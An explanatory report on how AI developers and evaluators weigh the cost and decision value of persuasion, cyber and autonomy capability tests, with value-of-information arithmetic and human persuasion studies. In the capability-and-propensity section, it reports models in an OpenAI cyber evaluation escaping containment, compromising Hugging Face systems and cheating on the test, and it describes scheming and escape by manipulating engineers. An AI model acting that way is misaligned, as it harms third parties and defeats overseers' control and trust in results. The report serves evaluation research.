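# Persuasion, Cyber and Autonomy Tests of AI Models: What Each Tells Decision-Makers for Its Cost

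## What persuasion, cyber and autonomy tests measure, and which decisions use them

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or talking people into decisions against their own interest. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before a release, and so do government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that training a general-purpose model tends to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones, often without the developer having sought them, so someone has to test for them. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other machines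 and pay its own running costs there.

Evaluators can rarely test the harm itself. They measure performance on proxy tasks instead, partly because carrying out the harmful activity from start to finish would be unethical or too expensive, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed budget and a few weeks before a release. The evaluator can afford either a study in which thousands of people talk to the new model or more attempts by the model at hacking and software tasks, perhaps with more computing power per attempt, but not both. Which would improve the release decision more?

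### One test of each kind

A persuasion test measures how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, chat with the model for at least five exchanges while it argues for one side, and then rate the belief again. They also decide whether to commit to an action and whether to put money behind it. A control group makes the same decisions after reading information cards. The Google DeepMind team ran nine such studies on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India.

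*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used much the same before-and-after design on 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. The conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the mean final rating of the people whom the model tried to persuade, minus the mean final rating of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the difference was 11.76 points. This result is not directly comparable with those of Akbulut and colleagues, because their control group also read cards slanted towards one side, which is a harder baseline to beat than no persuasion at all.

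The basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise. In the example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the model receives code containing a vulnerability, exploits it to reach hidden information, and passes if it submits that information, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to takeover of a corporate network, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

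An autonomy test measures whether a model can complete a long task without human help. Typically the model gets written instructions, a computer and a limit on how much text it may process, and a program then checks the result, for instance by running the model's code. Evaluators often compare the result with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. AISI sorts its autonomy tasks into precursors to hazardous skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication.

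Cyber and autonomy tests share most of their setup, while persuasion tests rely on a person's opinion of something. Cyber tests have a reputation for precision because a flag is either captured or not, whereas an opinion rating can drift for many reasons. But a precise score can still leave it unclear what a model could do in practice. The cyber test The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Persuasion results have a similar limit. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model can generate propaganda without supplying the trusted audience that political influence requires.

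### The decisions that use the results

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on tests of this kind. In Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, a worrying result can lead a developer to delay or pause training, change the training method, withhold the model, release it with stronger safeguards or to fewer users, or tighten security to prevent its theft.

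Test results can also inform decisions about further testing. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and planned new ones with monitoring and real-time incident response. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* observes that a full, high-quality test may waste money on a model that is far from dangerous. Such a model scores near zero, and the evaluator learns little. An easier test is enough if it is sure to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous and the full test is ready by then.

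The post also describes when each threat arises. Theft of the model is already a risk during training. Scheming, where the model feigns good behaviour to gain power, becomes a risk when the developer's own staff start to use it, and misuse becomes a risk when outsiders do. A persuasion result therefore seems to inform mostly the decisions about public release and its safeguards, since that is when outsiders start talking to the model. A high cyber or autonomy score bears on those decisions too, but also on security and internal use, where the developer has to act earlier.

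### Capability, propensity, and who does the harm

Tests can measure a model's capability, which is what it can do, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for measuring both, because a capability indicates a hazard but the likelihood of harm depends on whether the system will use it. It also acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

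Harm can come from misuse, when a person uses the model to cause it, or from the model acting harmfully by itself. Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (failing to behave as its developers and users intend), since an obedient model may help a criminal, and that a misaligned model may be too weak to hurt anybody. Shevlane and colleagues' heuristic for deciding what to test is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this heuristic, the evaluator measures capability and assumes bad intent. Evidence about propensity matters later, when the developer of a capable model wants to argue that it is safe to deploy anyway.

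None of the three areas concerns only misuse or only autonomous harm. Hacking skill could help a criminal gang or a model escaping its developer's control. Persuasion is most obviously a misuse risk, through fraud and propaganda, but Shevlane and colleagues' description of self-proliferation includes a model that escapes by inducing an engineer to help it. The word "autonomy" is also used loosely. Under the heading of autonomous systems risks, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an outside group's tests of deception, scheming and sabotage, which concern a model's propensities at least as much as its skill at long tasks.

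In July 2026 one cyber test produced evidence of both kinds. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The evaluators had set out to measure hacking ability, but they also learned something about how the models would use it. The cost of an automated cyber test now has to include secure containment.

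For persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, how much a model changes people when it tries, from propensity, how often it uses manipulative techniques. Manipulation here means persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning rather than offering facts and arguments. They instructed the model to use such techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so an evaluator with a small budget cannot rely on counting manipulative passages in transcripts to avoid most of the cost of recruiting participants.

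### Elicitation

A model may score low because it lacks an ability, or only because the test failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says good practice includes testing a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, allowing several attempts where an attacker would have them, and reading transcripts to find failures with trivial causes. The post reports that Google used basic techniques to raise performance from 5% to 100% on one class of tests in CyberSecEval 2, a set of cyber tests.

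Computing budget matters just as much. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its allowance went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An automated test can therefore look cheap because its token allowance is too small, and AISI says the most informative tests may be expensive.

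Persuasion probably does not respond in the same way. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, and a model in conversation cannot test an argument before making it. In an experiment close to a direct test of this, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 0.63 points on average across the commercial models. Instructing the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising persuasion from 8.34 to 10.60 points, and costs almost nothing. If these results carry over to newer models, the money in a persuasion test goes mainly to participants, while much of the money in a good cyber or autonomy test goes to tokens.

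### Google DeepMind's suite of 2024

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the test suite that is the clearest early case of one team testing all three areas. Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, reported the suite's scores for Google's open model Gemma 2 27B beside those of the company's larger Gemini models. Their tests included 102 capture-the-flag challenges in three sets, 10 self-proliferation tasks divided into 45 milestones, and four persuasion studies with paid participants. The paper says that two of the persuasion studies had 100 participants each but gives no number for the other two.

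| Test | Size | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking, easiest set | 76 challenges | 28 | 62 | 34 |
| Hacking, in-house set | 13 challenges | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hacking, Hack the Box set | 13 challenges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation, whole tasks | 10 tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation, milestones | 45 milestones | 16 | 25 | 22 |
| Rapport: would speak to the model again | 100 people | 65% | 70% | 75% |
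| Shift after the model argues for a false answer (minus = towards it) | 100 people | −1% ± 4% | −3% ± 5% | 1% ± 4% |

One of the remaining studies tested whether the model could get people to click a suspicious link, look up an email address or run obscure code. The other tested whether a model could get people to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. The average gift ranged from £2.61 to £4.10 across the conditions, with margins of error between £0.70 and £1.07. No model did significantly better than a request made without any conversation.

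These results are long out of date, since Mythos Preview was solving 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks by April 2026, but they are still useful for comparing methods. The charity study detected no difference between using a chatbot and not using one. The Hack the Box set and the ten whole tasks did not separate the three models either, because all three scored zero on both. The easiest hacking set clearly separated Gemini 1.5 Pro from the rest, but its 76 automatically scored challenges are also a small sample. The gap between Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra was 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points if the challenges are treated as independent draws.

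Thresholds were unsettled across the whole suite. In a talk that July, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) said that the tests were not yet at the level where a result would justify radical action, and she called the link between tests and threats "very rough". A few weeks of elicitation had also just raised scores by about 30%. The company had promised safeguards or security measures once its tests showed warning signs. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, the capability thresholds in its framework (levels of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer promises action) covered autonomy, biology, cyber and machine-learning research, but not persuasion, even though the company tested for it.

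### The common view as four claims

The usual opinion about how to spend a testing budget packs several things together. Taken apart, it holds that:

1. Persuasion tests cost more than cyber and autonomy tests.
2. Their results are noisier.
3. The thresholds that connect their results to action are vaguer.
4. Persuasion tests therefore deserve less money.

The first three are factual claims, and each could be true of some tests and false of others. Evidence from cyber testing already casts doubt on the second. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025, meaning that models score too high for the benchmarks to tell them apart. He also said that the field remains very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real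 environment. Even if the first three claims are true, the fourth does not follow, because a test's value also depends on how likely its result is to change a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Practice leans towards assessing cyber and autonomy but not persuasion. The summary of *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour as examples of what developers assess, but not persuasion. Others include all three areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers cyber offence, persuasion and self-replication among seven risks.

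No one appears to have published a side-by-side estimate of how much information each dollar of testing yields in each area. The nearest comparisons cover test methods and programme budgets. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares cheap, quick benchmarks with more expensive and more accurate probing by experts, and relays the advice to start with benchmarks and pay for experts when a score looks worrying. Either method could be used in any risk area, so this doesn't compare the areas. The European Commission has set budgets by area in a tender for outside help with assessing general-purpose models, worth €9.08 million according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million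 for harmful manipulation. These sums also cover risk-modelling workshops and the development of new tests, so they don't show how much information each euro spent on testing would yield.

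## How the value of a test is calculated

A test is worth paying for if it gives the developer a good enough chance of making a better decision than it would have made anyway. Decision theorists worked out how to value that chance in the 1960s, mostly for business problems. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, start with the option the decision-maker would choose without new evidence. For each possible result of a study, they ask whether the decision-maker would switch to another option, and how much they would gain by switching. If the choice stays the same, that result is worth zero. The value of the study, before anyone runs it, is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each result.

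Statisticians usually call this average the expected value of sample information. The expected value of perfect information is the same average for an imaginary study that always reveals the truth, so it is the most that any real study could be worth. Ronald Howard made the same point in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown number for a fee. The most a company should pay the clairvoyant is also the most it should pay for any research into that number.

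The cost of the study and the consequences of the decision must be measured in the same unit. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, a clinic director considering a new drug can count both the drug's benefits and the cost of a trial in patients cured, and convert side effects into cures at whatever rate seems right. An AI developer would have to put a price on the harm a release might cause, which is probably the hardest number to defend. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method also assumes that a loss twice as large is twice as bad. That is reasonable for modest sums, but less reasonable for a loss that would bankrupt the company or kill people.

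### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and amounts are in $ million. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, the loss is 100. The safeguards cost 5 and prevent the loss completely.

Without a test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10. Adding safeguards costs 5, so the developer adds them. Safeguards are better whenever the probability of danger is above 5 / 100 = 5%.

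With perfect information, the developer would pay for safeguards only if the model were dangerous. The expected cost would be 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, so perfect information is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

A real test makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the chance that it flags a dangerous model, and its specificity is the chance that it clears a safe one. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, there are four possible outcomes:

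- The model is dangerous and the test flags it: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.
- The model is dangerous and the test clears it: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.
- The model is safe and the test flags it: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- The model is safe and the test clears it: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The chance of a flag is 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135. A flagged model has a 0.09 / 0.135 = 67% chance of being dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards. The chance of a clear result is 0.865. A cleared model has a 0.01 / 0.865 = 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is below 5%, so the developer releases it without safeguards. The expected cost is 0.135 × 5 for the safeguards plus 0.01 × 100 for the dangerous models that the test clears, or 1.675 in total. The test is therefore worth 5 − 1.675 = 3.325.

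If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, the test clears the model with probability 0.03 + 0.63 = 0.66. A cleared model has a 0.03 / 0.66 = 4.5% chance of being dangerous, which is just low enough to go without safeguards. The expected cost is 0.34 × 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.7, and the test is worth 0.3.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test flags 65% of dangerous models and clears 65% of safe ones, the chance of a clear result is 0.035 + 0.585 = 0.62. A cleared model then has a 0.035 / 0.62 = 5.6% chance of being dangerous. That is still high enough that the developer adds safeguards, as it would after a flag. It pays 5 for them either way, so it gains nothing from the test.

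| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Chance of a clear result | Chance of danger after a clear result | Expected cost | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 5 | – |
| Perfect (1 / 1) | 90% | 0% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.95 | 86.5% | 1.2% | 1.675 | 3.325 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 66% | 4.5% | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.65 / 0.65 | 62% | 5.6% | 5 | 0 |

All the value of these tests comes from clear results, because the developer would add safeguards if it didn't test. A flag doesn't change that plan, while a clear result can save the developer the 5 that safeguards cost. If the developer planned to release the model unprotected, all the value would come from flags instead.

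Raiffa and Schlaifer also show how to limit spending on further tests. Perfect information is worth 4.5 and the first test is worth 3.325, so more tests can add at most 4.5 − 3.325 = 1.175. Adding them should cost less than 1.175, however good they are.

### The same test at different starting probabilities

Suppose the developer is already 98% sure that the model is dangerous, so it will add safeguards. Perfect information could save it the 5 only in the 2% of cases where the model is safe, so it is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.95 is worth nothing, because the developer would add safeguards whatever the result. The test clears the model with probability 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.117, but a cleared model still has a 0.098 / 0.117 = 84% chance of being dangerous.

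The same calculation for other starting probabilities gives these values:

| Starting probability of danger | Perfect information | Test with 0.9 / 0.95 | Test with 0.7 / 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.04 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.325 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect information is worth most at 5%, where the developer is undecided. The more accurate test has some value between about 0.3% and 33%, and the less accurate one only between about 2% and 11%.

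Even a precise test loses its value once its answer is known. Now that Claude Mythos Preview has finished the cyber range The Last Ones, nearly everyone will expect a stronger model to finish it too, so running it again would be unlikely to change a decision.

The value of a test depends so much on the starting probability that nobody can calculate it without first saying how likely they think the danger is. Raiffa and Schlaifer stressed that people with quite different starting opinions will often make the same choice once they have a large sample, but the decision whether to collect a sample at all depends critically on the starting opinion. They thought decision-makers had to state their best judgement even if they wished they had more evidence for it.

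### Why more information can be worth less

A test is valuable only if its result could change a decision, so the same test can remove more uncertainty in one case than in another and still be worth less. Claude Shannon's information theory measures the uncertainty removed in bits. When the starting probability of danger is 10%, the sharper test in the example removes about 0.27 bits on average and is worth 3.325. At 50%, it removes about 0.62 bits, since there is more uncertainty to remove, but it is worth nothing. A clear result would only lower the probability of danger from 50% to 9.5%, and the developer would still add safeguards.

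Howard argued that no theory based only on probabilities could measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. For example, if a man is as likely to lose all his money on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, the two events carry the same number of bits of information.

His main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, nor its rivals' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has a range only twice as wide as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below it whenever it expects a profit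 at that price. If the company knows only its own cost, it can avoid some unprofitable contracts but still can't tell which ones it will win.

Learning both numbers adds 29/96, which is more than the sum of the gains from learning each one alone. For other decisions, the combined gain could be smaller than the sum. For example, if a developer has already decided to hold a model back because of a cyber result, a persuasion result adds nothing to that decision. The values of a persuasion test and a cyber test that inform the same release decision therefore can't be added to get their combined value.

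### When one test is better for everybody

The sharper test in the example was worth at least as much as the blunter one at every starting probability. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their starting probabilities and whatever is at stake, if randomly scrambling its results could reproduce those of the other test. Otherwise, some decision-maker would do better with the other test.

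The test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 is a scrambled version of the test with 0.7 for both. Replacing a random quarter of the 0.7 test's results with coin tosses lowers both measures to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65. Similarly, the sharper test could be turned into the 0.7 test by keeping about 75% of its flags and changing about 28% of its clear results into flags, both chosen at random.

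Many pairs of tests have no such ranking, because which test is better depends on what the developer would do with a flag. Suppose test A has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.6, while test B has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. Test A rarely misses a dangerous model but raises many false alarms. With a 10% chance of danger and safeguards that cost 5, test A is worth 2.605 and test B only 0.655. Now suppose the developer can prevent the loss only by postponing the release, at a cost of 50. Without a test, the developer would take the risk and release. A flag from test A raises the probability of danger to just 22%, which isn't enough to justify postponing, so test A is worth nothing. A flag from test B raises it to 87%, which is enough, and test B is worth 2.55.

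Neither a cyber test nor a persuasion test ranks above the other in Blackwell's sense, either. They measure different abilities, so nobody could produce the results of one by scrambling the results of the other. Cyber tests may well be more precise overall, but that wouldn't make them more valuable for every decision.

### Small tests can be worth nothing

Information often lacks the diminishing returns that people usually expect from spending, where the first dollar does the most good. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends the theorem. The original version requires a limited number of possible truths and results, result probabilities that change smoothly as the amount of information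 rises from zero, and a best choice that does not jump when a little information arrives. If information is useful at all under these conditions, its returns must increase over some range before they can diminish.

A weak test barely changes the probability of danger, so a developer choosing between two options does what it would have done anyway. In the worked example, with a 10% starting probability and sensitivity and specificity both equal to s, the value of the test is 14s − 9.5, or zero if that is negative. Raising s from 0.5, which is equivalent to a coin toss, to about 0.68 adds no value. Above that, each further percentage point adds 0.14.

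An evaluator can partly fix this by moving the cut-off, the score at which the test flags a model. Lowering it might give the worthless test, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.65, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.3. The test would raise far more false alarms, but its clear results would be more reliable, and it would be worth 0.4. The evaluator therefore has some choice over sensitivity and specificity, and the best choice depends on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake would be.

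Even with the best cut-off, small studies are poor value. Take an invented persuasion study in which dangerous models score a little higher than safe ones on average, with normally distributed error. With 100 participants, the gap between the two averages is 0.4 standard errors. It doubles each time the number of participants quadruples. If the developer's stakes are the same as before, and it picks the best cut-off for each size of study, the values are:

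| Participants | Value of the study ($ million) | Value of each added participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | almost 0 | almost $0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | about $400 |
| 400 | 0.47 | about $1,500 |
| 1,600 | 1.86 | about $1,200 |
| 6,400 | 3.80 | about $400 |

If each participant cost $1,000, also an invented figure, the study with 100 people would cost $100,000 and be worth about $30,000. With 1,600 people it would cost $1.6 million and be worth $1.86 million. With 6,400 it would again cost more than it was worth. A developer in this position should run a fairly large study or none. According to Chade and Schlee, the theorem implies that buyers do not purchase small quantities of information and that a small change in its price can make demand jump.

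The theorem can fail when two options are tied at the outset, because even a weak test can then decide between them. In the example, this happens at a starting probability of 5%, where the value of the test is 9.5s − 4.75 and begins to rise as soon as the test is more accurate than a coin toss. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information alone that makes its first increment worthless for every decision-maker.

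How often increasing returns occur also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, found that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. For someone planning a study, the most useful measure is probably the number of observations, because observations are what cost money. Chade and Schlee, crediting Moscarini and Smith, report that returns to added observations eventually fall, but they also give a case where returns keep increasing with sample size. Half the budget may therefore buy less than half the value.

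### The chance of missing a dangerous model

The calculation so far has treated an AI model as either dangerous or safe, with one test to decide which. Developers run many tests of different difficulty on a series of improving models. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this situation mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, y, and orders the tests by the level each can detect. Each AI model has a true level, yₜ, which the evaluators cannot see. A test for a level above yₜ never detects anything. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects.

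How well the tests cover each part of the scale is described by a function r(y), which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity. It is a rate, unlike the sensitivity in the worked example, which is a probability. Over a very short stretch of the scale, the chance of detection is r(y) times the length of the stretch. The estimate ends up at or below some level y only if every test between y and yₜ fails to detect anything. Multiplying the chances of failure over all the short stretches gives the formula:

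P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from y to yₜ.

Suppose the developer has a danger threshold at 5 and the scale ends at 10. The chance of missing the crossing altogether, even once AI models reach the top of the scale, is the exponential of minus the total area under r(y) between 5 and 10. Two cases show how much coverage above the threshold matters:

- If r(y) is 0.5 throughout, the area is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of a miss is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.
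- If r(y) is 0.5 up to 6 but only 0.1 above that, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss is exp(−0.9), or about 41%.

The tests at the threshold are equally good in both cases, but the second developer has few tests for anything much more dangerous. Even in the first case, an AI model at level 6 has a 61% chance, exp(−0.5), of going undetected, because only the tests between 5 and 6 can detect it.

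Bova and colleagues also calculate how late the warning comes. If danger rises by 1 per period, the average delay is about 1.5 periods in the first case and 1.27 in the second. The second set of tests is worse, and its average delay is shorter only because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects. A short average delay is therefore not enough to show that the testing is good.

They also try the reverse arrangement, with weak coverage below 6 and strong coverage above. This eventually detects most crossings, but on average about one period later than even coverage, and it gives evaluators a poor idea beforehand of how close the threshold is. They advise evaluators who are building up a set of tests over time to balance tests near the current level of ability with harder ones. They assume that when a new AI model arrives, the results of tests its predecessor could have passed are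 already known, so only tests in the newly reached range add information.

This calculation applies the miss chances to the worked example, assuming that a dangerous model sits at the top of the scale and that the test never flags a safe one. Perfect information is worth 4.5, and each miss turns a loss of 5 into a loss of 100, so the value of testing is 4.5 − 0.10 × 95 × the chance of a miss. That value is about 3.7 with even coverage and about 0.6 with weak coverage above 6.

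Bova and colleagues assume that safe models never get flagged, which keeps the mathematics manageable, and they suggest relaxing this assumption. It matters little when the response to a flag costs little. In the worked example, lowering specificity from 1 to 0.95 costs the developer only 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225. If the response were to postpone the release at a cost of 50, false alarms would matter much more, and a set of tests that looked excellent in this model could be a poor guide to action.

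Bova and colleagues also make a sign error. They define the bias of the estimate as its average minus the true level and call it positive, but it is negative because the estimate can never exceed the true level in their model. With a constant r(y) of 0.5, evaluators underestimate danger by about 2 points on average once the true level is well above zero. The sign error does not affect the miss chances.

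The single scale is a bigger limitation when comparing persuasion with cyber and autonomy. An AI model might be excellent at hacking and mediocre at persuasion, so one number can't describe both. Each area would need its own scale, threshold and r(y), as well as an estimate of the harm from missing a threshold crossing.

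## Persuasion experiments with human participants

In the worked example, each participant in a persuasion study cost $1,000. At published rates, researchers pay a participant about $3.50 for a conversation of typical length. These studies have other expenses, but the gap is wide enough that their reputation for being expensive and noisy needs checking against real studies.

### From first rating to treatment effect

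A persuasion experiment works like a medical trial, with a conversation in place of the drug. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four of them to compare AI models with skilled human persuaders. Three of the four measured attitudes, in these steps:

1. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies.
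2. Each participant rated one of ten UK policy proposals on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the average.
3. Software assigned the participant at random either to a persuader, human or AI, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.
4. The two sides exchanged text messages for 2 to 10 turns, with a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participant whether a person or a machine was writing.
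5. The participant rated the proposal again.

The treatment effect is again the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their first ratings. The researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups start out alike on average. Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group finishes at 62 and the control group finishes at 51. The effect is 11 points rather than 12, because ratings would have risen 1 point without any persuasion.

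Dropout can bias the comparison if stubborn people leave an argument more often than a pleasant chat, because those who remain in the group that heard the argument are then easier to persuade. In the four experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after meeting their partner and before the final question, and in two of the experiments the share differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive.

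### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in 2025 that personalising the arguments had only a small effect. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to pack the conversation with facts worked best.

The information prompt looked like a cheap way to bring out a model's full persuasive ability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried it on newer models in two experiments, with 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

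| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the November figures have standard errors of 2 to 5 points. However, GPT-4.1 had already shown a clear drop in August, when the standard errors were about 1 point.

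An evaluator who relied on the 2025 recipe could have underestimated GPT-5's persuasiveness by almost half. Elicitation therefore matters in persuasion tests, and it costs more than writing a prompt because each extra prompt needs its own group of participants.

### AI against human persuaders

Chen and colleagues also compared the August models with campaign advertising. On the immigration question, a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points (95% interval 11.0 to 16.0), and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average (18.5 to 22.1). On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used the human figure from an earlier experiment. That figure was 5.9 points after adjustment, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Both comparisons favour the chatbots partly because a conversation lasts longer than an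 advertisement. The median chatbot wrote 614 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the humans a much better chance. Their elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for a second study after two coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

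| Human persuaders | Conversations | Effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

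Much of AI's lead probably came from writing more and faster. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, the models only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The size of the effect therefore depends on the chat interface as well as the model. A result from long, fast messages may be a poor guide to persuasion on a service that limits message length.

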